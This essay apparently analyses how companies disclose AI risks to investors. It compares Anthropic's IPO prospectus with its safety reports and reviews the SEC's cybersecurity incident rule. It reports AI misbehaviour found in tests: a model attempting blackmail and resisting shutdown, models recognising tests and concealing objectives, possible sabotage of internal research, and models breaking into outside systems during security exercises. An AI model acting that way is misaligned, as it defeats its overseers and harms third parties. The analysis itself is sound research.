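The averages cannot be literal counts across all 50 companies, because eleven legal sentences in each of 50 filings would make 550, more sentences than the whole sample contains. The study may have counted some sentences more than once, or left companies with no such sentences out of the average. The ranking is safer to rely on than the figures. Companies wrote most about new laws and lawsuits, then about rivals and the cost of keeping up.

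Among the societal risks, 27 of the 50 companies warned of large-scale misuse such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, a danger that comes mainly from other people's tools. Nineteen warned that AI might lack capability or robustness, the category closest to an ordinary technical failure. None mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, or multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. The researchers also found nothing on AI's environmental harms, job losses from AI, or AI-generated material polluting the information supply. Their breakdown has no entry for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values.

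Finding no mentions among 20 randomly chosen companies is statistically compatible with as many as 14% of all companies mentioning the hazard. The lack of mentions by the ten technology companies is more informative, because they included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which develop some of the most capable models, but it dates from early 2025. By January 2026, Meta warned in its annual report of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", according to Allmendinger and colleagues. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. Warnings about bias also spread quickly. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a count by the research group Autonomy in which the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year.

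The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to third parties who supply bad data or misuse a model. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use AI technologies. Such warnings can be true, but how easily a third party can misuse a model depends partly on how its developer trained and tested it, which the companies rarely acknowledged. Cognizant, an IT services company, came closer to acknowledging this when it told investors that AI applications need significant investment in testing for "security, accuracy, bias, and other variables". However, it presented this safeguard as a threat to profit margins and gave no test results.

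Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe boilerplate as common in all three groups of companies, but they base this on reading 50 filings and acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure it.

### Measuring specificity

Accounting researchers had already developed such measures for risk factors in general. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu published one of the best known in 2016, in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*. Their software recognises the names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money. The score is the number of these items divided by the number of words:

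$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{names, dates, times, percentages and sums of money}}{\text{total words}}$$

The logic is that a sentence with a supplier's name, a date and a dollar figure is hard to copy into another company's filing. The method also takes little work, is consistent and requires no personal judgement about each passage.

Microsoft was among the first companies to publish a risk factor about AI, in its 10-K of August 2018. It warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed", that "datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information", and that controversial uses of AI could damage its reputation. The text, which Allmendinger and colleagues reprint, is 171 words long including its heading. Only the name "Microsoft" counts towards the score, which is therefore 1 in 171, or 0.6%.

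A drafter who wanted a better score could write this instead (the wording is invented):

> Microsoft, based in Redmond, Washington, sells AI products in the United States, Germany and Japan. In 2019, flaws in them could cost us more than $1 million.

This version has eight countable items in 27 words, so it scores 30%, about 50 times as much. It is less informative about the technology than the original, which at least mentioned biased data.

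Another invented version draws on a real finding from November 2018, when a researcher reported that Microsoft's face analysis software attributed more negative emotions to black basketball players than to white ones.

> Our software for reading emotions in faces may score black people's expressions as more negative than white people's. Employers who use it to screen video interviews could reject good applicants.

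The passage describes what kind of system is at fault, what it gets wrong and who could suffer, but it scores zero because it contains no names, dates or amounts.

| Version | Countable items | Words | Score | What it reveals about the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text of 2018 | 1 | 171 | 0.6% | Algorithms may be flawed and data biased |
| Rewritten with names and figures | 8 | 27 | 30% | Nothing beyond "flaws" |
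| Rewritten with the failure | 0 | 30 | 0% | The kind of system, the error and a possible victim |

Even the engineers' account of the invented roadworks fault would score under 2%. It answers all five questions about a technical risk, but the only item that clearly qualifies for the score is the month of May, because the method excludes plain counts such as "6 of 400 runs". The measure was designed for financial risks, where the important particulars are usually names and sums. For a technical risk, they are more often conditions, such as rain at night, or mechanisms, such as following old lane markings.

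Other studies measured repetition. Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2015) calculated the share of a report's words that fall in sentences containing very common four-word phrases. Stephen Brown and Jennifer Tucker (2011) compared each year's management discussion with the previous one, on the assumption that unchanged text contains little new information. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to summarise company disclosures and measure their redundancy. These methods are good at detecting copied and padded prose, but they can fail to flag a report that describes a trivial fault in original words.

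Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure content more directly, using a language model to rate each passage on AI risk in British annual reports as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how the harm would come about or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage must describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

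Of the 643 reports from 2025 that mentioned AI risk, 67 (about 10%) were mainly substantive, or 4.3% of all reports published that year. About 79% were moderate and about 11% were boilerplate. The substantive share of reports that mention AI risk has stayed near 10% since 2023, although the number of such reports has grown several times over. The typical British warning therefore names an area of risk but gives no further detail.

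These figures are approximate. Each report received the rating that most of its passages had, so a report with one excellent paragraph among several vague ones would not count as substantive. The researchers tested their model's labels against 474 passages annotated by one person. The model was good at identifying passages about risk, but its labels for the kind of risk matched the annotator's much less closely. The researchers also warn that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective. A passage can be rated substantive without being technical; their example describes spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act, and doesn't mention anything the systems might do wrong.

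### Comparing warnings with real failures

Studies can also start from incidents and check whether the company had warned of them. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents from three public databases, choosing those where the company responsible had made filings both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the risk factors in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, using language models whose labels agreed closely with a human coder's. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing.

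Companies disclosed the risk of technical failures more often than average. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The undisclosed share of technical failures fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. This suggests that risk factors now mention most of the general ways in which AI systems break down.

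But matching by type is a lenient test. Microsoft's sentence about biased datasets counted as a warning of the face analysis problem, even though it didn't mention faces, emotions or race. The researchers checked 94 incidents in which the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. One of their coders, a language model, classified the best-matching passage for each. In 46 cases the passage described the harm for the same kind of AI system, in 43 it was general or about another system, and in 5 it didn't fit. Combined with the main result, this suggests that companies had given a reasonably specific warning of only about one incident in five.

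Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46 specific matches. It has described crashes involving its driver assistance in its risk factors for years, and by 2021 it stated there that its vehicles had been in accidents and would be again. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 matches were specific, and its filings rely on a few broad sentences about "harmful content, inaccuracies" and similar problems. Tesla shows that a large company can warn investors about a named product and a physical danger. However, Tesla would gain little from being vague, because its crashes are visible, frequent and expensive.

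Companies rarely improved an existing warning after an incident. In 845 incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after. Companies left the passage unchanged after 45% of these incidents, and after another 44% they edited it without adding anything about that type of risk. They revised it to refer to the technology, product or harm involved after fewer than 3%. In April 2026, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned of problems with AI agents in its annual report that January. It reworded the warning in its next filing but added nothing about this type of risk and did not acknowledge that the risk had materialised.

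In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test to 307 incidents at 21 companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and event reports for the following 12 months for any passage that identified the incident itself. They found such a passage for 4 incidents (1.3%). In 3 more cases, the company disclosed only a legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the company used general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and 84 of these passages covered both. The few events that companies disclosed tended to involve large sums or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise.

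That is roughly what one would expect of very large companies under the materiality test, and neither study shows that a company broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla rated 215 of their 307 incidents as limited in severity. Both studies also depend on databases compiled largely from news coverage, which can't include faults that engineers found but the press never heard about. Filings could add the most to public knowledge by disclosing those faults.

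### What investors learn

Most of the research finds that investors pay attention to risk factors, even though they are so general. John Campbell, Hsinchun Chen and colleagues (2014) studied risk factors in the years after the SEC began requiring them in annual reports. They found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and devoted more of the text to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors' assessments of a company's risk and value reflected the disclosures. Hope, Hu and Lu later found that share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and that analysts could assess those companies' risks better.

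The effect may have weakened since then. The 2019 study by Beatty and colleagues, which traced the growth of risk factor sections, also found that markets reacted less to those sections after the 2008 financial crisis.

The main evidence on AI comes from *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues. The study used keywords to find passages about AI in 10-Ks from 2010 to 2023, then classified them with ChatGPT. Each additional percentage point of AI specialists in a company's workforce was associated with a 0.6% higher probability of discussing AI. These discussions were, on average, informative about the companies. They predicted faster growth in sales and employment the following year, even after controlling for the number of specialists.

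Cao and colleagues also found that companies disclosing AI risks later had higher tail risk, a greater chance of extreme losses for shareholders. In *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, a summary of the research on CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add that companies disclosing more AI risks had more volatile share prices, and that option prices implied more volatility to come. These correlations don't show that anyone learns from the disclosures, because a company that stakes its business on a new technology will probably have both a volatile share price and a long list of AI warnings.

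An average can also hide companies that mislead. *Strategic AI Disclosures*, a working paper by Daniel Donelson and colleagues (2025), uses filings from 2016 to 2023 to study companies that obscure or overstate their AI investments. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier research, list it as offering no insight into specific AI risks.

Markets appear to use information about AI hazards when they have it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Tianqi Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. Investors may have taken the warning into account in advance. They also have sources other than company filings. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measured AI risk from 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles and found that investors demanded extra return for exposure to only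 some kinds of AI risk.

The market evidence is compatible with the criticism that risk factors are empty. Tests of market reactions measure whether companies with more warnings differ from companies with fewer, and even a vague warning can reflect such a difference. If one carmaker warns that its "driving software may contain errors" and another has no such warning, an investor learns that the first company depends on driving software and the second probably doesn't, but not what the errors are. A risk factor can therefore help investors price a share while being useless to a driver, or to an engineer at another company whose software has the same fault.

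Warnings about AI risk also become less informative as more companies give them. A mention distinguished a company when only 4% of companies made one, but it does so much less now that most large companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 972 cases in which a company first disclosed a particular type of AI risk. More than a quarter fell in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT's first full year, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at the company. Most companies seem to have added warnings because AI was being widely discussed. Earlier cybersecurity research cited in the paper found that warnings predicted later breaches less well after SEC guidance led companies to give them regardless of exposure.

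Companies now also use AI to write the warnings. *When AI writes risk*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US risk factors published between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences the researchers classified as AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less in the minutes after such a filing appeared, and prices moved less and more slowly.

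The 38% is a rise from a starting level, and few companies can have drafted their filings with AI before ChatGPT existed. The method therefore probably labels some human boilerplate as machine-written, which would help explain why the flagged sections look standardised. Companies with little news may also be the most willing to let a model draft the text. Even so, a language model trained on thousands of old filings is well suited to producing another typical one, but it can't describe a fault known only to the company's engineers unless someone supplies the details.

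## What AI developers told investors, compared with their own safety reports

Most of the companies in these studies use AI or sell it alongside other products, so one faulty model seldom matters to the whole business. Anthropic sells little besides its Claude models, so a serious failure could be material to its shareholders. The company also already publishes detailed technical accounts of what its models do wrong. Its prospectus would therefore be one of the likelier securities filings to describe technical AI risk precisely.

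### How long the risk sections are

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, 24 days before the shares began trading. Its risk factors start on page 26 and take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) puts them at 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words, or about 29%.

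Some of that length has little to do with AI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the risk sections of several technology companies' IPO filings. Meta's had 15,600 words, while the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's section also includes long passages on ordinary business risks, such as having to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments even if customers leave.

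The risk section of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May, is much shorter. Its 38 pages (26 to 63) have to cover rockets, satellites and the social network X as well as xAI and its Grok chatbot. SpaceX gave its primary industry as code 7370, the SEC's category for computer programming and data processing, so it didn't present software as a sideline. But a fault in Grok would have to be more serious than a similar fault in Claude to matter to the company as a whole, so Anthropic's filing is the harder test of whether a developer will be specific.

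OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It would be the obvious third case, but its draft IPO filing is still confidential.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the warning that attracted the most attention. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and run them without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It said misuse, weaponization and a high degree of autonomy would make the danger worse. Anthropic also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", either because their goals differ from what people intended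 or because they try to preserve themselves.

The warning about Anthropic's own use of its models is more technical. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. If those models were misaligned, meaning they pursued something their developers did not intend, they could undermine the research or "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Vulnerabilities in training are the most serious possibility, because a fault in one model could pass to its successors.

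Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills notes a related warning that autonomous models could work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

Anthropic warned that individual insurers, and even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This implies that such an incident could cause more damage than the hurricanes and plane crashes that insurers routinely cover. If insurers couldn't cover the damage, victims would have to rely on Anthropic's own assets and bear any remaining loss themselves.

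Other warnings concern things that have already happened. Anthropic said its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It disclosed that models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests.

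This is far broader than the filings for 2024 that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined, none of which mentioned dangerous capabilities.

### Five hazards side by side

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. It also publishes risk reports under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it wrote for itself. These reports set out threat models, evidence and safeguards. Several of the examples below are from 2025 and concern models that Anthropic has since replaced. The examples show what the company can publish about a hazard, not how dangerous its latest models are.

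**Help with weapons.** Anthropic told investors that its models could assist weapon makers and that it had deployed safeguards, which it called "incomplete". The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 2.53 times as high on average as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its policy's threshold for stricter protections, known as ASL-3, so it applied them. In a research paper earlier that year, Anthropic had tested one type of safeguard, filters that screen questions and answers. On an older Claude model, the filters reduced the success rate of automated attempts to obtain forbidden help from 86% to 4.4%.

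In Mills's account of the prospectus, the warning about blackmail applies to AI models generally, including Anthropic's. The Opus 4 system card describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options. In June 2025 Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from several developers, and found that instructing the models against it reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

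An investor who reads about the blackmail without being told that it happened in a fictional office might think Claude had threatened a customer, so a vague warning can overstate a hazard as well as understate it.

**Sabotage by models used inside the company.** The S-1 describes plausible ways for a misaligned model to do damage but gives no indication of how likely Anthropic considers them. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on this question for Opus 4. After examining several routes to sabotage and the monitoring that might catch them, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Although this rating isn't a number, outsiders can still dispute it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

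A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which is one reason alignment could become harder to measure. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more, which gave them some idea of how much the test results might overstate how well it behaves. Investors can learn from the warning that measurement may get worse, but not how unreliable it already is.

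What developers told investors is closest to their safety reports on break-ins during security tests. Anthropic told investors that in one incident a model had used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. The company added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

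In July, Anthropic had given a fuller account of three of the four incidents. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which helped run the tests, they could reach the internet. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts, and suspended any security tests that might reach the public internet. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) adds that 15 real systems downloaded a malicious software package that one model had published, and that another model scanned about 9,000 targets.

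The table scores each account on the five questions about a technical risk. A specific answer gets 1 point, a general or partial answer gets ½, and no answer gets 0. The S-1's scores cover only the passages described here, so a detail elsewhere in its 335 pages could raise them.

| Hazard | Account | Which system? | What failure? | What conditions? | How often or how badly? | What safeguard? | Total |
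|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | S-1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1½ |
| | Technical reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Blackmail | S-1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| | Technical reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sabotage in internal use | S-1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | Technical reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ |
| Tests that models recognise | S-1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| | Technical reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ |
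| Break-ins during tests | S-1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3½ |
| | July announcement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The S-1 scores 10 out of 25 and the technical accounts score 24. The exact totals depend on judgement, and the choice of hazards favours the technical accounts, since Anthropic had published test results or an investigation for all five. A more robust finding is the pattern across the columns, which shows that Anthropic usually told investors what could go wrong but gave no rate or severity in four of the five cases.

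A high score also doesn't make a safety report reliable. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish, and few outsiders can repeat the work. A report can answer all five questions about the scenarios the developer thought of and still miss the failure that occurs. The July incidents happened because the people running a safety test were wrong about the test itself.

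Like Anthropic's, xAI's technical documents contain figures that investors could use. xAI's 2025 safety framework allowed a model to be released only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4's rate was 43%, according to its model card. An investor might consider the limit lenient, but would need both numbers to reach that view.

### Where the S-1 is specific

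The account of the break-ins scores highest partly because the break-ins had already happened. Under the Ninth Circuit's rulings on Alphabet and Facebook, Anthropic could not safely describe them as only a possibility, and once it mentioned them, it had to say enough to avoid a half-truth.

That pressure doesn't always produce detail. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Like the invented carmaker's admission of past errors, this statement doesn't reveal how often the problem has occurred, on which models or with what consequences. Anthropic could have disclosed how often it occurred and on which models without helping an attacker.

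Publicity may explain the difference better than the law does. Reporters had covered the break-ins for three months, so investors would have noticed if the S-1 had given them only half a sentence. Circumvented safeguards get much less attention unless serious harm follows.

The extra length seems to have added more topics rather than more detail about each. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that much of it was pro forma and that Anthropic repeated many points. Repetition helps lawyers, who want each warning to be complete if a court reads it alone, but it doesn't add information. The engineers described the roadworks fault in three sentences. Anthropic could have added descriptions of that length for a hundred hazards and made its risk section less than a tenth longer.

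### Whether investors learned of any new hazard

Anthropic had already disclosed all five hazards in its own publications. It wrote about blackmail and weapons in May 2025, models recognising tests that September, and sabotage in October. It announced the first three break-ins on 30 July 2026. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the fourth on 10 September, more than six weeks before the S-1 appeared.

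No securities rule prompted Anthropic's July announcement. The company was still private, so it had no periodic report in which to disclose the incidents. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident involving its own models on 21 July. Two days later, according to Alspach, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts, and it published its findings a week after that. Two of the three affected organisations didn't know their systems had been entered until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had said nothing, there might have been no complaint from a victim, no news story and no entry in an incident database.

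In July, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the incidents had led to the theft or exposure of sensitive information, but the S-1 describes a model accessing an individual's personal information. That detail may come from the fourth incident, or it may go beyond what the company knew or reported in July.

The prospectus mainly adds information about the business, such as whether insurers could pay for a catastrophe, which system cards don't usually discuss. Newspapers had reported in 2025 that insurers were reluctant to give large AI developers full cover, but in the prospectus the company itself told prospective shareholders that cover might not exist. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also presents "closing the loop", meaning using AI to develop better AI, as its core business plan and says it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

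Investors should read the warning about internal use with that claim in mind. A manufacturer that found a tool dangerous might stop using it and accept slower production, but Anthropic says it can't do the same without falling behind. While the safety reports describe the hazard in more technical detail, the prospectus better explains why the company will keep taking the risk.

### Candid about dangers, vague about their size

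Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" and says that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its risk factors. The passages on concealment and declining measurement support the first judgement, because they cast doubt on the evidence Anthropic uses to show that its models are safe. The company also conceded, as few do to buyers of their shares, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

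Mowshowitz thinks the same document plays down the danger "quite a lot". He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical matters. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

Anthropic's lawyers wrote in its risk factor that "concerns have been raised", without specifying who raised them or how worried those people are. The sentence would be true whether they put the chance of AI destroying humanity at one in four or one in a million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's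 *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described those events and raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would turn such fears into a risk factor.

Including Amodei's estimate would not have made the filing more technically specific, because it is a personal judgement rather than a test result and doesn't identify a system, a failure or a safeguard. But investors could reasonably want to know that the person running the company holds this view.

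The warning is also softer because it is conditional. Anthropic says that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers lack appropriate safeguards. It says in a separate passage that its own safeguards are incomplete and may fail, so readers must combine the two passages to see that Anthropic doesn't claim to have appropriate safeguards. Mills and Mowshowitz are therefore both partly right. Anthropic was candid about the kinds of danger its models pose, but much less forthcoming about how likely those dangers are.

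### Costs to shareholders and costs to others

Chakravorti criticises the filing for discussing catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and the concentration of power only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise.

He is right about the framing, but it follows from Item 105, which concerns risks to the company and its securities. Some of his examples of omitted harms are also weak. He mentions people whom a Dutch government fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, Polish doctors whose skills declined after they relied on software for examining the bowel, and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. These cases show that AI can harm people who never agreed to use it, but Anthropic had no reason to list other organisations' failures in its prospectus.

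Overreliance is a better example, since it could easily happen with Claude. If a company's staff stop checking the model's work, errors will reach patients or customers who have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that human oversight can fail under pressure to be productive. An investor would also want to know how often oversight fails, because customers who have to pay people to check everything save less by using the model.

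The omission is more awkward for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. It states on the cover of the S-1 that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically to their shareholders on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures on this have so far described effort rather than results, and proposes a second document for the public. But the duty to consider outsiders doesn't change what Item 105 requires, so Anthropic can accept that duty on the cover and still describe harm to outsiders mainly as a cost to its business.

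Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If a model causes harm, a plaintiff could use a safety report to show that the company knew of the danger. A developer that never ran the tests would face less of this risk. Anthropic still publishes its results, but the legal risk might deter a more cautious company from doing so.

### Whether a prospectus should repeat a safety report

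Anthropic could reasonably defend leaving out this detail. Its system cards, which include the blackmail rate, are free to read, and the test of materiality takes account of all the information available to investors. Developers release new models every few months, so test results printed in a prospectus could soon be out of date. Including them would also expose Anthropic to the stricter liability that applies to prospectuses if any figure were wrong.

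This defence works better for individual test results than for the overall picture. Investors don't need every score from a system card, but they could use a short statement of which hazards had crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy, what protections the company had then applied, and where to find the evidence. Describing the protections and pointing to the evidence would take a sentence or two per hazard, and would make it easier to see whether the next year's 10-K reported an improvement.

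The defence also depends on the company continuing to publish good safety reports. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report when they release a new frontier model, but developers still largely choose what to test and how to present it. A developer could comply with a thin report and still cite it to justify a vague risk factor. Companies that only build products on other developers' models usually publish no comparable safety report, so their securities filings may be the only official account of the risk.

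## What the cybersecurity incident rule shows about event reporting

No SEC rule requires a company to report an AI failure when it happens. The closest precedent is the cybersecurity incident rule, which the SEC adopted in July 2023 after trying for 12 years to improve disclosures through guidance alone.

### What guidance achieved

In 2011, SEC staff acknowledged that no disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned cybersecurity. But existing requirements, including the one on risk factors, could oblige companies to discuss attacks, as the SEC (2023) noted when it adopted the rule. The commissioners issued their own guidance in 2018, though several of them considered it too weak.

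Haapamäki and Sihvonen review the research on this period in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*. Gao and colleagues (2020) found that cybersecurity warnings became longer and more common between 2007 and 2018, with a noticeable rise after the 2011 guidance. Li and colleagues (2018) report that as the warnings spread, they became a weaker sign of later breaches.

SEC staff can also press a company by sending a comment letter about its filing. Calderon and Gao (2022) studied letters from 2004 to 2019 and found that the number about cybersecurity jumped in 2011 but not after the 2018 guidance. Companies took 26 days on average to reply, and only about 10% met the recommended ten-day deadline. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no significant link between receiving a letter and the length or specificity of a company's later cybersecurity section, although only 4% of their companies had received one.

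Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say the effect of the guidance on quality is still debated. Bundschuh and Fassbach are more favourable, writing that cybersecurity disclosures "quickly matured" in breadth and specificity, but they offer no measurements. There is much stronger evidence that guidance led to more text.

### From the attack to the filing

The 2023 rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. It works in five steps:

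1. An incident occurs. The definition, which eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* reproduces, covers an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. It includes systems that the company uses but doesn't own, such as rented cloud servers.
2. The company decides whether the incident is material, using the ordinary securities law test. It must decide "without unreasonable delay". Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* notes that a continuing investigation is no excuse for reporting late.
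3. The company files within four business days of that decision, however long ago the attack took place. The US Attorney General can delay the filing if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.
4. In the filing, the company describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, along with its actual or likely material impact on the business.
5. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so and amend the filing later.

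AdaptHealth, which supplies home medical equipment, used the full four business days. On 15 June 2026 an attacker claimed to hold its data. The company decided on Saturday 27 June that the incident was material, and it filed on Thursday 2 July. It reported that the attacker had tricked their way into a contractor's session and taken patient data and a file of passwords for insurance billing.

That filing was more technical than the rule requires, since Item 1.05 does not expressly ask how the attacker got in. Companies may also leave out "specific or technical information" about their planned response, their systems or possible vulnerabilities if the detail would impede the response, according to the rule text in Debevoise (2023), a law firm's comparison of the proposed and final versions. This exemption is narrow, because describing a vulnerability that the company has already fixed would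 rarely impede its response. But companies do not have to disclose the withheld details later, because the duty to amend covers only required information that they did not have when they filed.

Investors have limited power to enforce the deadline, so enforcement depends mainly on the SEC. Lynn (2023) notes that Item 1.05 falls under a limited safe harbour from liability under Rule 10b-5. Filing late also doesn't take away the company's right to use Form S-3, a shorter registration form for selling more shares.

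### How many incidents companies reported

At first, many companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. By May 2024, only about 10% of the filings described the incident as material, according to Freshfields, a law firm. That month Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to report other incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary disclosures. Mondaq's *SEC Encourages Public Companies to Disclose Immaterial Cybersecurity Incidents under Item 8.01* quotes his concern that mixing the two "could be confusing for investors". Gerding (2024) also pointed out that a company that starts with Item 8.01 must still decide whether the incident is material and, if it is, file under Item 1.05.

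Companies followed his advice, as these counts show:

| Count | Period | Under Item 1.05 | Under other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise (2025) | December 2023 to February 2025 | 26 companies | Not counted |
| Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) | From April 2024 | 15 companies | 26 companies |
| Debevoise's later tracker, in ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026) | December 2023 to May 2026 | 29 companies | 50 companies |
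| *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) | Before and after the rule | 48 filings | 261 filings |

The totals are not fully consistent, partly because some sources count companies and others count filings. But all three sources that counted incidents both under Item 1.05 and under other items found more under other items. The last of these used software to identify 8-Ks about cyber incidents by their content, and found that even after the rule took effect, about two thirds were filed under other items.

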